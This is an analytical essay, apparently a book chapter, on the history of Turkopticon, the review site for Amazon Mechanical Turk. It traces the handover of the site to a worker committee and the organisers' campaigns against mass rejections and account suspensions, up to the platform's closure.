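By 2018 the people who ran Turkopticon were worn out, and Irani's 2025 chapter describes burnout among its volunteer maintainers as "endemic". The founders had spent unplanned days repairing the site after their hosting company upgraded its server. For years they answered users' questions by individual email, until in about 2013 they moved the questions to a mailing list where users and moderators could also reply. Irani and Silberman hoped people would get to know one another there too. The list spread the work of answering questions, but two people with other jobs still had to fix the site when it broke.

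They had no reliable money either. The founders paid for the early server themselves, and fellowships and university research funds supported much of their work. In 2013 they called this "an unsustainable foundation for such a critical tool". Funders usually pay researchers to find out something new, not to keep a server running, and the money stops when the project ends. Workers who check the ratings still need the server after that.

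Irani was also tired of doing Amazon's job. She writes that Amazon, without asking, had left the care of workers to Turkopticon and the workers' forums. When a worker lost a day's pay, other workers offered sympathy and a warning for next time, and Amazon could leave its rules alone. She says that in ten years Amazon did nothing about the causes of the harm workers recorded. This is slightly too harsh, since from 2014 Amazon required requesters to give a legal name and tax number. Even without Turkopticon, though, Amazon probably would not have done more, because it had plenty of workers to spare.

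The reviews also had not led workers to organise. The founders had hoped that workers who warned each other about bad requesters would come to see themselves as a group and act together, but after a decade they were still mostly warning each other.

The founders couldn't easily settle disagreements among users. Turkopticon (2019) explained in a notice on its website that whenever they followed one group's suggestions, another group that had been quiet would say how terrible the change was. They had no way to make decisions that most users would accept as their own. Silberman and Irani had already conceded in 2016 that Turkopticon worked to some extent like an autocratic government, with design and policy "in the hands of a small group of technocrats", which was much the same thing they had criticised Amazon for.

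### Praise for the wrong people

Between 2009 and 2015, journalists published 15 articles about Turkopticon, under headlines such as "Union 2.0: how a browser plug-in is organizing Amazon's micro-laborers". The founders were pleased at first, because they had wanted to start a public argument about working conditions.

Turkers, who collected and discussed press coverage on their forums, were less pleased with it. One pointed out that the articles cast workers as dopes. In these stories, technologists had built a digital sweatshop and two kinder technologists had come to fix it. Irani and Silberman accepted the criticism and named the pattern the "design savior complex", after the complaint that development projects let white people play the saviour.

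The articles left out most of the ways workers supported one another. Turkers ran the forums, raised money to host them, taught newcomers and lent money to people in trouble. One had been running a spare copy of Turkopticon. Journalists look for launches and inventions, so they overlooked work like years of forum moderation. "Union 2.0" was also a poor description of Turkopticon, which some users liked because it had nothing to do with unions.

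Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, told the founders that the sympathetic articles could do direct harm. Reporters quoted earnings of $1 to $2 an hour to shock readers, but some readers signed up as requesters, expecting to hire people for next to nothing. Nobody counted these requesters, so the size of the effect is unknown, though Milland was in a good position to notice them.

Irani and Silberman changed how they dealt with other people's interest in the project:

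- They told journalists that Turkopticon was a small part of a network of forums, and sent them to the moderators.
- They refused to help with a story unless the journalist also spoke to workers.
- When a professor invited them to talk about ethical requesting in an online course, they sent him to the forum moderator Rochelle LaPlante, who gave the interview.
- They began citing workers' writing as the work of experts, in the way they cited other researchers.
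- A start-up offered to buy Turkopticon, and they turned it down on the ground that workers had written the reviews that gave the site its value.

Researchers also pooled money so that a Turker from Toronto could attend the main conference in the founders' field in 2014. The fee alone was at least $500, or more than six weeks of full-time work at $2 an hour.

Requiring journalists to speak to workers was a good rule, but it worked best for workers who could safely be visible. Those who feared suspension would not give interviews, so reporters tended to hear from a few people who were willing to talk often. The start-up's offer shows more clearly how much depended on the founders. By their own account, they made the decision to refuse it. They protected the reviews and the reviewers' email addresses, but workers had no say and would have had none if the founders had wanted the money.

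The two also came to think that praising workers' creativity would not change much. They give the example of a woman who translates from English into Italian at home for a start-up. Her parents may be feeding and housing her, and she may be good at the work because she loves Italian poetry. The start-up pays her per translation and may know little about translating, but investors value it as a software company, at a higher price than they would put on a temp agency. The company already profits from her talent, so an article admiring that talent would not change her pay. Workers needed some power over the terms of the work to change that, and taking charge of their own tool could be a first step.

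### Close it or hand it over

Before handing the site to workers, the founders considered closing it. In *Sunsetting/archiving projects*, a January 2019 message to a mailing list for people who maintain software and other systems, Irani (2019) asked for help finding money to "responsibly sunset Turkopticon". She wanted to hire an organiser to wind it up with care for the people who relied on it.

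By February the plan was to let users help decide. The organiser would ask the site's users "shut [down] or handover?" and whether they had an alternative. If enough wanted to run it, the organiser would help people who had never met learn to work together. If most were content to leave, the organiser would help them move to something else.

In July Turkopticon announced a grant from the Open Society Foundation, a New York philanthropy, to fund some programming and an organiser for about a year. It invited workers to join the committee that would choose the organiser and offered them $15 an hour. That was more than seven times the median wage researchers had recorded on Mechanical Turk, so workers would not lose income by attending meetings.

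The University of California, San Diego, which held the grant, kept 10% for administration. To be paid in ordinary money, each worker would have had to register as a supplier, provide a social security number and pay tax on the money, so Turkopticon offered prepaid debit cards instead. The notice also answered an accusation the founders evidently expected, that they were "using TO to line their pockets with foundation money", and apologised to past volunteers whom nobody had got back to. Irani now had tenure and could give the project more time.

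At the workshops that followed, the founders and forty workers chose to train Turkers and their allies as organisers instead of hiring an outsider, because Turkers already knew how people behaved in this scattered workforce. Several of the forty stayed on to form a committee with some allies.

Forty people is fewer than one for every thousand of the 56,000 accounts that users had opened by 2016, and these were the people who cared enough to come. But the founders had invited everyone who had ever contributed, whereas they had chosen their first moderators by writing only to the most prolific reviewers. Nobody outside Amazon had a list of Turkers from which to draw a fair sample. The committee later partly made up for this with surveys, monthly online forums and regular contact with the moderators of other sites.

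The Employee Rights Center, a San Diego worker centre that helps workers who have no union, advised the new organisers, including Irani. It also took over some of the finances, because it could pay workers more easily than the university could.

The committee agreed by consensus that its mission was to organise "mutual aid, resources, and advocacy" to make Mechanical Turk work a good job and improve conditions for all workers. Mutual aid is help that people in the same position give one another without going through an employer, a charity or the state. The members deliberately did not define a good job, since workers were supposed to work that out together. "All workers" was a promise not to help one group at another's expense. The committee had members in the United States, Britain and Venezuela, so a campaign to reserve the best tasks for Americans, for example, would have shut out some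 of its own members.

Only Turkers could vote on key decisions. Irani, the programmers and other allies could argue for what they wanted, but workers could overrule them. This was the biggest change in the project's history, but someone still had to propose the options, find the money and do the work, and Irani did much of all three in the early years.

Moving Turkopticon off the founders' university server was the last step of the handover. In March 2021, Stanley wrote in *Living in the Hidden Realm of AI* that the organisers were still working on the move, to make the site "100% worker-run". Turkopticon later moved to servers that the committee controlled, and its *Newsletter 15* (2021) announced a new homepage that December. For at least the first year and a half, then, workers were making decisions about a site that a university could have switched off.

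Reaching workers outside the United States took longer still. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Krystal Kauffman, who followed Stanley as lead organiser, says that many were nervous about speaking to Turkopticon in case Amazon found out and suspended them. The organisers held forums for workers only and avoided using people's names. Kauffman estimates that someone from Amazon tried to get into 98% of them, and says the organisers usually spotted them within minutes. Nobody outside the group can check that figure. Amazon replied that many of Kauffman's claims lacked "context and important details", but did not tell the magazine which ones. Whoever was trying to get in, the fear affected who took part and gave Turkopticon a good reason to keep little information about its members.

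### Three attempts at running the software

Moving the site to a new server did not enable workers to run it. Irani's 2025 chapter describes three attempts to hand the project over to them, and she acknowledges that the first two failed.

| Attempt | Who did the technical work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teach workers to code | Two Turkers, tutored by a master's student in computer science | Failed: the system needed years of training |
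| Rebuild the site with ready-made tools | Two undergraduates, using products such as WordPress and Airtable | Failed: the cheap tools did not fit and the flexible one cost too much |
| Recruit engineers who would follow workers' decisions | Volunteers from the Tech Workers Coalition | Lasted, and the site became more stable |

In the first attempt, the two Turkers started with HTML, the language that describes what is on a web page, and the code that runs in a visitor's browser. But a page of ratings also depended on a database, the program that answered requests from the extension, the server's operating system and the network. Each had its own language or rules, and a fault in any of them could take the site down, so a beginner who had learned to change the wording of a button still couldn't have repaired such a failure.

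Irani blames the education system, which trains a few engineers for industry and leaves everyone else unable to control the computers they depend on. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the project had to start with beginners. Turkers had already written many of the scripts that others used every day. One had written most of Turkopticon 2, and Miku had run a working copy of the whole site. Perhaps these people had moved on or did not want the responsibility. Anyone repeating the experiment should ask such people first, since teaching a capable programmer how one server works is much quicker than teaching someone to program.

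The second attempt was to avoid programming altogether. WordPress lets people with no training publish a website, and Airtable lets them build a database that looks like a spreadsheet. If the undergraduates could rebuild something like Turkopticon with such tools, workers could change a question or add a rating themselves. The undergraduates found that the cheap publishing systems were mostly for running shops or selling content. Airtable was flexible enough but far too expensive, because it was designed for paying businesses, while Turkopticon had collected hundreds of thousands of reviews and charged nobody.

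The third attempt no longer relied on workers to do the technical work. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist network of people in the technology industry, supplied engineers who maintained the software and changed it as the Turkers directed. Irani calls this "solidarity software engineering". In 2021, the organisers told users that they had a software team and hoped people were noticing fewer failures.

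The arrangement worked best because workers could make decisions about the site without being engineers, provided they could choose who maintained it. But the engineers were volunteers who could lose interest or take a new job, and the workers couldn't simply hire replacements. They would then own a site that nobody on the committee could repair. The main script was last updated in November 2023, nearly three years before Mechanical Turk closed. It may not have needed more updates, but the organisers had been discussing an overhaul of the review system since 2021, and it never went much beyond the pay brackets.

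Irani also acknowledges that engineers and data workers are not natural allies, since many engineers benefit from the cheap work that Turkers do. She thinks the alliance was possible because these engineers also wanted to change their own industry. Another project could not count on finding such people.

### Paying for workers' time

A Turker who spends an hour in a meeting loses an hour's earnings, so an organisation that relies on unpaid time tends to consist of people who can afford to give it. The Open Society grant solved this problem, but only for a fixed term. Irani was also wary of depending on foundations, because their wealthy backers can limit what an organisation feels free to do.

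The organisers therefore asked for small, regular donations from technology workers and the labour movement. Stanley's appeal reversed the usual roles: "So today, we Turkers are the requesters!" By her account, two well-known academics ignored her when she asked them for support, although they had won large grants for projects meant to help Turkers.

Regular donations suit this kind of expense much better than single gifts. If ten workers met for two hours a week at $15 an hour, the meetings alone would cost $15,600 a year. Sixty-five donors giving $20 a month would cover that, and if five of them dropped out, the group could shorten a few meetings. If a single foundation funded the meetings and decided not to renew, they would all end at once. Irani's chapter does not give the sums the appeal raised, but the group was still asking for donations at the end of 2025.

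The organisers also offered cash prizes to draw people to the two-hour forum in December 2021. A prize draw costs less than paying everyone by the hour, and it may bring in workers who would never volunteer for a committee. But most attendees get nothing, so paying everyone the same rate is fairer for a meeting that makes decisions.

Some of the money went directly to workers in trouble. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*, Turkopticon raised money for a mutual aid fund when Amazon suddenly locked some Turkers out of their accounts. About 30 had contacted the group. Some could not access money they had already earned and could hardly have waited for a campaign to succeed.

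### From Turkers to all data workers

In 2024 the committee decided that Turkopticon would serve all data workers, whatever platform they used. Most AI labelling no longer happened on Mechanical Turk, and many Turkers already worked on several sites. Kauffman announced the change and promised to continue the existing work on Mechanical Turk, especially the campaign against mass rejections.

The organisers joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project supported by the Distributed AI Research Institute in which data workers investigate their own working conditions. Participants included content moderators in Kenya, Syrian refugees in Lebanon and workers in Venezuela. During 2025, two of Turkopticon's organisers contributed to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity on American data workers. They also spoke to journalists,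 appeared on podcasts and addressed a conference of Michigan school boards.

The decision was well timed, since Amazon closed Mechanical Turk two years later, and a group that existed only to improve the platform would have had nothing left to do. The decision also changed the organisation. Turkopticon had been a tool that thousands of people used between tasks, and it became a small group that spoke publicly for data workers. Its list of what it did in 2025 includes research, interviews, alliances and a workshop on the difficulties of running a worker-led organisation, but not the review site.

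Irani argues that these speakers were not tokens, because they had learned what Turkers wanted through surveys and years of organising. That defence is reasonable when they talk about Turkers, but weaker when they talk about a moderator in Nairobi, whom Turkopticon had never surveyed and who had no vote on its committee. The rule that only Turkers could vote had kept power away from academics and engineers, but it also excluded the data workers whom the group now wanted to help. After 30 September 2026 there were no working Turkers, so any version of the rule would need a new definition of who counts as a member.

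### Measuring participation

Researchers have several ways of judging whether people who take part in a project have any power over it. The oldest in common use is Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", from 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation, where officials stage participation to win people over, up to citizen control. Consultation is in the middle, where officials ask people's opinions but need not act on them, and partnership and delegated power are above it.

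Mona Sloane and colleagues apply a similar idea to machine learning in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to make a project look fairer than it is. They distinguish three kinds of participation, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates with examples:

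- **Work.** People contribute labour or data, sometimes without pay or consent, as when a company trains a model on what its users have written.
- **Consultation.** Designers ask people what they want, for example in a single focus group, and then make the decisions.
- **Justice.** People have a lasting relationship with the project that benefits them too, and they share in deciding how to build the system and whether to build it.

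The 2024 paper also describes the "Parameters of Participation", a framework that combines the ladder with other research. Fernando Delgado and colleagues developed it and used it to examine the goals and scope of 80 research papers on participatory AI. It helps separate how much say people have from the range of matters they have a say in. Turkopticon's moderators, for instance, had a lot of say over which reviews to hide but none over whether the site should exist.

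In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues write that big American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s because asking office workers for advice produced better software and saved money. The workers did not have to benefit, and the process was very unlikely to give them more power. Birhane and colleagues also insist that people must know they are participating, which rules out counting everyone whose data a company has collected as a participant.

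These frameworks mostly deal with companies and researchers who build AI systems, so they fit Turkopticon imperfectly. Its founders had no product to sell and were trying to help workers against a platform. The frameworks are still useful because they shift attention from the founders' motives to who could decide what. The table shows who held each of five kinds of control.

| | 2008 | 2009 to 2018 | From 2019 |
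|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim | The founders, after reading 67 workers' answers | The founders | A committee of workers and allies |
| Who designed the tool | The founders | The founders, with advice from users; a volunteer wrote most of Turkopticon 2 | Workers decided and volunteer engineers built |
| Who moderated | Nobody, as the site had not launched | Nobody regularly for about two years, then workers whom the founders had invited | Worker moderators |
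| Who controlled the servers | The founders | The founders through a commercial host, later the university | The university until at least March 2021, then the committee |
| Who could stop the project | The founders | The founders, the host or the university | The committee, once it had the servers |

The 2008 survey was consultation by Sloane's categories. It was better than most consultations because workers' complaints became the questions on the review form, but workers had no way to object to what the founders did with their answers.

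Over the next ten years, workers wrote reviews without pay. If each of the 290,000 reviews on the site by 2016 took three minutes, workers had put in 14,500 hours. Unlike users whose data a company harvests, reviewers knew what they were doing, and other workers benefited. But reviewers did not govern the site that depended on their labour, although moderators and members of the mailing list had some influence over its design. Arnstein might have placed the moderators near partnership and ordinary reviewers no higher than consultation.

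### Whether the early tool was participatory design

Irani and Silberman regarded Turkopticon as compatible with Scandinavian participatory design, and there is a good case that they were right. Like the Scandinavian designers, they took workers' side in a conflict instead of pretending to be neutral. They started from workers' complaints and stayed with the project for a decade, during which moderators helped shape the site's policies and screens. By the standard of *Power to the People?*, Turkopticon did better than the corporate projects of the 1970s because the people advising on the tool were its intended users.

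However, workers never had the power to say no. The Scandinavian designers worked with unions that could bargain with an employer and carry on without the designers. Turkers could suggest features, which the founders could accept, decline or forget. The Scandinavian tradition also aimed to give workers more power over their employers' procedures and over the law, but in its first ten years Turkopticon changed little beyond what workers could see on a screen. The clearest evidence is from January 2019, when Irani was looking for money to close the site. She wanted to do it kindly and soon decided to ask users first, but it was up to her whether they were asked.

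The second case is stronger. Before 2019, Turkopticon was a tool that two sympathetic designers made for workers with workers' advice, and "participatory design" suggests more shared control than there was. This is a weak criticism of what the designers did in 2008, when the forums were small, Turkers were anonymous to one another, and no organisation existed that could have taken joint ownership. It is a fairer criticism of the years after 2013, when they had experienced moderators, an active mailing list and at least one Turker who could run the site. They were already writing about how much power they had, but they didn't give it up until 2019.

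From 2019 workers had a large part of what Sloane's third category requires, including a say in whether the project should continue. Most of the evidence for this comes from Irani and the organisers, who had good reason to describe the handover as a success. A Turkopticon organiser reviewed Irani's chapter before publication, which is a useful check on whether workers recognised the account, but that organiser was not an outsider either. The decision to train organisers shows that workers could change a plan, though Irani seems to have been happy with the change. A vote in which Turkers overruled an ally who strongly disagreed would be better evidence of their control, but her chapter does not describe one.

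Participation also depends on the people who connect workers with money and technical help. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls these people brokers and examines how they handle the power the role gives them. Irani was Turkopticon's broker. She found the grant, brought in the students and knew the researchers and journalists. She could quickly hand over her vote, but her contacts, salary and experience of writing grant applications were harder to pass on. Training organisers was a sensible way to start, and Stanley and Kauffman later made many of the group's public appearances and appeals.

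Someone who starts a tool like this can make the eventual handover easier by writing down, before launch, who controls each thing that could stop it:

1. the web address and the server
2. the database and its backups
3. the code and the account that publishes the browser extension
4. the bank account
5. the right to sell the project or close it

At least two people should have access to each of the first four, and one of them should be a worker as soon as a worker is willing. For the fifth, the founder can promise not to sell or close the tool without asking its users, and set a date, perhaps two years after launch, for offering them full control of that decision. If no users want it by then, the founder will at least learn this before burning out.

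## Campaigning for changes in the platform's rules

Before she became Turkopticon's lead organiser, Stanley did about 80 simple tasks for one requester, then paused to wait for him to approve some of them. He rejected them all. She wrote to him and later emailed Amazon, but neither replied. On Turkopticon, she found that many other workers had reported the same treatment. Stanley told the story in a newsletter that Irani reprints in her chapter. The reviews could keep other workers away from that requester, but only he or Amazon could remove the rejections from Stanley's record.

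Reviews also came late, because a worker had to lose money before there was anything to report. When a requester posted thousands of quick tasks, workers could finish most of them before the first warning appeared.

### What 80 rejections did to a worker's record

The approval rating counted every rejection equally, so a requester who rejected 80 one-cent tasks lowered a worker's rating as much as one who rejected 80 long surveys. A worker needed 19 approvals for each rejection to have a rating of 95%, and 99 approvals for each rejection to have a rating of 99%. The two workers in this table are invented, but the arithmetic follows Amazon's definition of the rating.

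| | Newer worker | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before the mass rejection | 495 of 500 (99%) | 99,000 of 100,000 (99%) |
| Rating after 80 rejections | 85.3% | 98.9% |
| Approvals in a row needed to regain 95% | 1,120 | none |
| Rating if only ten of the 80 rejections counted | 97.1% | 99.0% |

The newer worker now has 85 rejections, including her earlier five. She needs 85 × 19 = 1,615 approvals for a 95% rating and has 495, so she must earn 1,120 more from tasks open to someone with an 85% rating. If each takes a minute and pays a cent, she will work for almost 19 hours and earn $11.20. Getting back to 99% would take 7,920 more approvals. The veteran loses the pay for 80 tasks and can otherwise carry on as before.

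In its 2023 report, Turkopticon quotes a worker whom one requester had rejected 57 times. The worker's approval rating fell to 96%, and the worker expected to need another 5,000 tasks to get back to 99%. If those were the only rejections, the true number was about 4,300. Another worker, on the second day on the site, had eight rejections and believed it would take 7,000 or 8,000 approvals to reach 99%. It would have taken 792. A beginner who overestimates by a factor of ten might well give up.

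Most requesters who rejected good work were probably not trying to steal it. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied 437 comments that Turkers had posted about Amazon's participation agreement, and traced unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions and technical errors as well as to malicious requesters. But the rules gave even honest requesters a reason to reject good work. If a fault in a requester's form made 10,000 answers useless, he could avoid paying the full price plus Amazon's fee by rejecting them all.

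### Dynamo and the academics

Workers who wanted to change this had to ask for the same thing at the same time, which was difficult because their forums were scattered. Salehi and colleagues opened a website called Dynamo in 2014 to make it easier. A worker described an idea in at most 140 characters, and other workers voted it up or down and argued about it in a forum thread. The idea became a campaign if it got 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. The campaign's supporters could then draft documents on a wiki and sign them by clicking a button, and the Dynamo team emailed them about progress.

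In six months, 470 Turkers registered. They discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The ideas included a worker-run replacement for the Masters qualification and a worker-run rival to Mechanical Turk.

The larger campaign grew out of the fake reviews that economists had posted on Turkopticon that summer. A university ethics board had approved the experiment, and the Turkers concluded that such boards knew too little about their work to protect them. They wrote 23 pages of guidelines for academic requesters, covering pay, privacy and how to behave on workers' forums. By early 2015, 171 Turkers and 45 researchers had signed the guidelines.

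The guidelines treat pay below the US federal minimum wage as underpayment. Turkopticon's organisers later avoided the question of what counts as underpayment because it divided workers. The drafters in 2014 only had to satisfy the 171 people who chose to sign, a tiny share of the workforce.

Academics were also easier to put pressure on than companies, which had no ethics boards. *About the project*, which introduces the guidelines on Turkopticon's site, sets out what a worker could do if a researcher broke them. She could email the researcher and copy in the organisers. If that failed, the organisers would help her write to the ethics board, and in serious cases to the researcher's colleagues or university administrators. Amazon later recommended the guidelines to new requesters on its blog. Salehi and colleagues saw some requesters cite the guidelines in their tasks, but did not measure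 whether requesters who signed them paid more.

The other campaign was a set of letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. Turkers were tired of articles that presented them as downtrodden and wanted Bezos and the public to see who they were. After weeks of discussion, only six people had written. With the group's agreement, researchers who knew journalists asked one for advice and then set a deadline for finished letters. Another burst of activity followed an article in The Guardian. The organisers also raised $60 to post a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers for a three-minute break in which they could read about the campaign. In the end, 21 Turkers published letters on the site. Two early writers received personal replies, and one got what they had asked for. The campaign did well as publicity but did not change any of Amazon's rules.

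Salehi and colleagues describe two ways a campaign could fail. It could stall when people lost momentum, usually because the next step was unclear or too much work for one person. The guidelines stayed half finished for weeks until one Turker spent twenty hours completing the first draft. A campaign could also run into friction when someone's criticism soured the mood. One Turker objected that the guidelines advised requesters on asking workers to install software, which Amazon's terms forbade. Another feared that the letters would attract lawmakers' attention and put the site at risk.

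Trying to fix one problem could cause the other. When the team suggested deleting a disputed section to restart progress, the person who wrote it objected. The researchers learned to set deadlines for arguments, make provisional decisions that anyone could reverse, and turn vague complaints into proposals that people could accept or refuse. They also arranged small successes, such as publishing the guidelines on a well-known academic blog.

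This seems to have worked, but it depended on salaried researchers who spent more than a year talking to over 100 Turkers. Someone earning a few dollars an hour could not easily have done that work. Dynamo also depended on Amazon, which later disabled the method Dynamo used to register members.

### The petition for a cap of ten

The committee that took over Turkopticon after 2019 could pay workers for some of this labour, and had picked an issue that nearly all of them agreed on. Its members consulted several forums and some friendly requesters, then published a petition on Coworker.org, a non-profit site that hosts workplace campaigns. The petition probably went up in December 2021, since Turkopticon's New Year newsletter reported more than 500 signatures in under a month.

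Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, as the petition was called, is addressed to five named people at Mechanical Turk and makes two demands:

1. When a requester rejects all the work, Amazon should limit how many of the rejections affect a worker's approval rating, for example to ten a day.
2. Amazon should consult a coalition of workers' forums about other improvements.

This was a modest request, since requesters could still reject everything, keep the answers and pay nothing. The organisers conceded that there were bad workers and that requesters needed some way to deal with them. They also argued that new requesters would get their work done faster if Turkers stopped fearing a mass rejection. That is plausible, since unrated requesters attracted work more slowly than well-rated ones in the economists' experiment.

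The wording would have needed more work, in the kind of discussion the second demand asked for. If "all" meant every task, a requester could have avoided the cap by approving one answer in a thousand. A daily limit would also have done little for a worker who received 80 rejections at ten a day for eight days. And if the cap applied whenever a requester rejected everything one person had done, it would have protected someone who submitted 5,000 random clicks. Amazon could have solved all three problems by applying the cap per batch, whenever a requester had rejected, say, more than half of the answers from all workers together.

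The petition had over 2,200 signatures by March 2022, according to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 17* (2022), and 2,301 by May, so it had nearly stopped growing. Requesters and technology workers had signed as well as Turkers. Even if every signature had come from a Turker, the signers would have been less than 1% of the workforce, which researchers had estimated in 2019 at 250,000 or more.

Amazon agreed to a meeting, which lasted thirty minutes. The organisers reported that the Amazon staff listened but would not say much. They said to expect news in the following weeks, but in May Turkopticon was still waiting. According to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, written that September, the only solution Amazon offered at the latest meeting was its page of advice to requesters. The advice was good, but requesters were free to ignore it.

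The organisers had little bargaining power. The people who signed did not threaten to stop working, and Amazon could have replaced them if they had. Requesters paid Amazon's fees, and most had no reason to demand a change that protected workers from requesters.

### AI Insights

The organisers' strongest case was a company called AI Insights, which registered as a requester, posted one batch of tasks in about July 2022 and approved the work. By then Amazon showed workers each requester's approval rate, which a respondent to the 2008 survey had asked for in one of its fullest answers. AI Insights had a rate of 99%, so it looked safe to work for.

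On 19 August AI Insights posted two more batches, with more than 70,000 tasks in total, each paying one cent for a single click. There was little other work that day, and Turkers took the tasks quickly, some doing hundreds. AI Insights rejected every task soon after the worker submitted it, and its approval rate fell from 99% to 5%. All the tasks together were worth only about $700 to the workers. One who had lost $1.31 wrote, "It's the impact on my rating that's hurting the most." Another was on their first day on the site.

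A requester normally had thirty days to reverse a rejection. More than forty days after the event, a few workers reported on the forums that their rejections had disappeared. The reversals stopped the same day. Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers* gives the results of a form that 35 affected workers filled in. They had submitted 3,639 tasks between them, and four of them had 121 rejections overturned in total. That is 3.3% of the tasks, which is consistent with the rise in the company's approval rate from 5% to 9%. The same share of both batches would be fewer than 3,000 tasks, worth less than $30. The organisers never found out who reversed the rejections or why only some workers benefited.

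The 35 workers had done an average of 104 tasks each. A worker with 500 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would have had an approval rate of about 83% after 104 rejections, or 98% under the cap.

Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue, We're not Able to Make any Retroactive Changes*, which Kauffman wrote in April 2023, gives the organisers' account of what followed. Several Amazon representatives told them that the rejections were unfair. The task's code had contained a mistake, and AI Insights had rejected the work and then ignored everyone's messages. One representative asked whether the organisers knew what name the company was now using. At a meeting in March 2023, an Amazon engineer promised to look into a possible solution. When the organisers asked for news a few weeks later, they were told "we're not able to make any retroactive changes", the reply Kauffman used in her title.

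The organisers quote only that one written line from Amazon. The rest is their own report of conversations, though it is detailed and they published it while the talks were still going on. Krista Pawloski, another organiser, gave a similar account on a Mozilla podcast that year. The organisers had brought a Turker to a meeting because her rating had dropped so low that she could no longer work on the site. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair and "actually claimed that they could not" remove them. That claim is hard to believe, because somebody had removed some of them after the official deadline. Amazon may not have had a convenient tool for correcting so many records at once, but it had the engineers to build one.

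Irani writes that over three years of campaigning, Amazon corresponded and met with the committee but took no concrete action. She argues that the campaign still strengthened the organisers' alliances and taught them how Amazon and its requesters operated. They learned, for instance, that the thirty-day limit was not a technical barrier. But workers did not get the rule change they wanted. In June 2026, Turkopticon was still promising on its home page to fight until something changed.

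### The case for keeping rejections

Amazon had some reason to be cautious about weakening rejections. A requester who buys 10,000 answers cannot read them all, and a person paid by the task earns most by clicking at random. A requester who cannot reject such work has to pay for it. If rejections do not affect the worker's rating, the worker can move on to the next requester with a clean record. Fraud was also a problem. According to Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, people shared worker accounts and traded in fake ones. Amazon suspended those it discovered but admitted that it could not identify every bad actor on the first day.

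Language models then made cheating easier and harder to detect. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers had used one to summarise abstracts of research papers for a task on Mechanical Turk. They inferred this from workers' keystrokes and from software that tried to tell machine-written text from human writing. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* repeats the higher figure. The study covered a single kind of task, which the models of the time already did well, so the share may have been much lower for tasks that took a single click. Workers' habits have also probably changed a great deal since the study, which was done a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Still, a machine's answer is no use to a researcher who is paying for human judgement, so it is reasonable for the researcher not to want to pay for it.

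This is a good argument for letting requesters reject particular answers, but not for rejecting everybody's. Even on the highest estimate, more than half the workers wrote their own summaries, and rejecting the whole batch would have punished them along with the cheats. Rejecting whatever detection software flags is also risky, because the software makes mistakes and Turkers had nobody to appeal to. Turkopticon recommended that requesters test workers' skills before hiring them, which would have kept out some careless people without harming anyone's record.

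### Suspended accounts

The organisers had more success when they asked Amazon to correct mistakes with individual accounts. Often, a worker suspended by Amazon's software wrote to the company and got no reply, then Turkopticon raised the case and Amazon reviewed it. By 2024 the organisers had a regular procedure for this. They also asked Amazon to explain new tax forms, helped requesters with billing problems and sent Amazon staff a weekly report of requesters with low approval ratings. If those ratings came from Amazon's own site, the company already had the figures. Amazon does not seem to have told the organisers what it did with the reports.

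In May 2024, Kauffman described all this as a "working relationship" with Amazon. In *Mass rejections are still very real*, written after another mass rejection one September, Turkopticon's organisers complained of "minimal communication" over the years. Both descriptions could be accurate, because reinstating one worker took Amazon a few minutes and set no precedent, while changing how the approval rating worked would have affected every requester on the site.

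A suspension was worse than a mass rejection because it cut the worker off from money already earned. Workers in some countries could not get their earnings by bank transfer and could only spend them in Amazon's shop. One of them, with more than 210,000 approved tasks, told Turkopticon that they constantly feared being suspended and losing the savings in their account. To get cash, this worker bought things on Amazon for friends and relatives, who paid them back.

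The sudden lockout for which Turkopticon raised mutual aid money happened in early 2024. 404 Media reported that some workers could not even reach the records they needed for their tax returns. Pawloski was also locked out, with up to $200 in the account. Kauffman says that the organisers and Amazon exchanged messages for two weeks without finding the cause. The suspended workers then met, compared what they had done, and within half an hour traced the problem to one task, after which Amazon fixed the problem.

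Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* describes a larger wave later that year. From May, Amazon told some American workers that it had suspended their payment accounts and they could not work until this was resolved. They could still use the same payment methods to buy things from Amazon. Customer service staff passed some workers between departments and advised some to open a second account, which broke Amazon's terms. Two workers who took the advice lost the new accounts as well. A 68-year-old man told Kauffman that he could not buy food or pay his rent.

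Turkopticon put a form online on 25 August and had 305 reports of suspensions by the end of the first week of September. It could confirm only 146 reinstatements by the time the article appeared. Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers, that it had fixed every account and that the organisers' figures were wrong. It disputed when the suspensions had started, but declined to give its own dates. The organisers probably undercounted suspensions, because they heard only from workers who knew of them, and may have overcounted unresolved cases, because some workers may not have reported back once their accounts were working again. The workers met again to look for a common cause, but this time could not find one.

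Pawloski had done nearly a million tasks since 2008, with about 140 rejections, and hardly used the site after the January lockout. A near-perfect approval rating had not protected Pawloski from Amazon's software.

### The closure

Amazon ended the dispute over its rules by closing the platform. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing ones that it would add no new features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Some workers took this as a warning. On 25 August news broke that the whole site would close on 30 September.

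Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the yellow banner on the site that announced it, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another on forums. Amazon's email arrived two days later. Workers therefore had about five weeks' notice, and many were losing work they had done for years.

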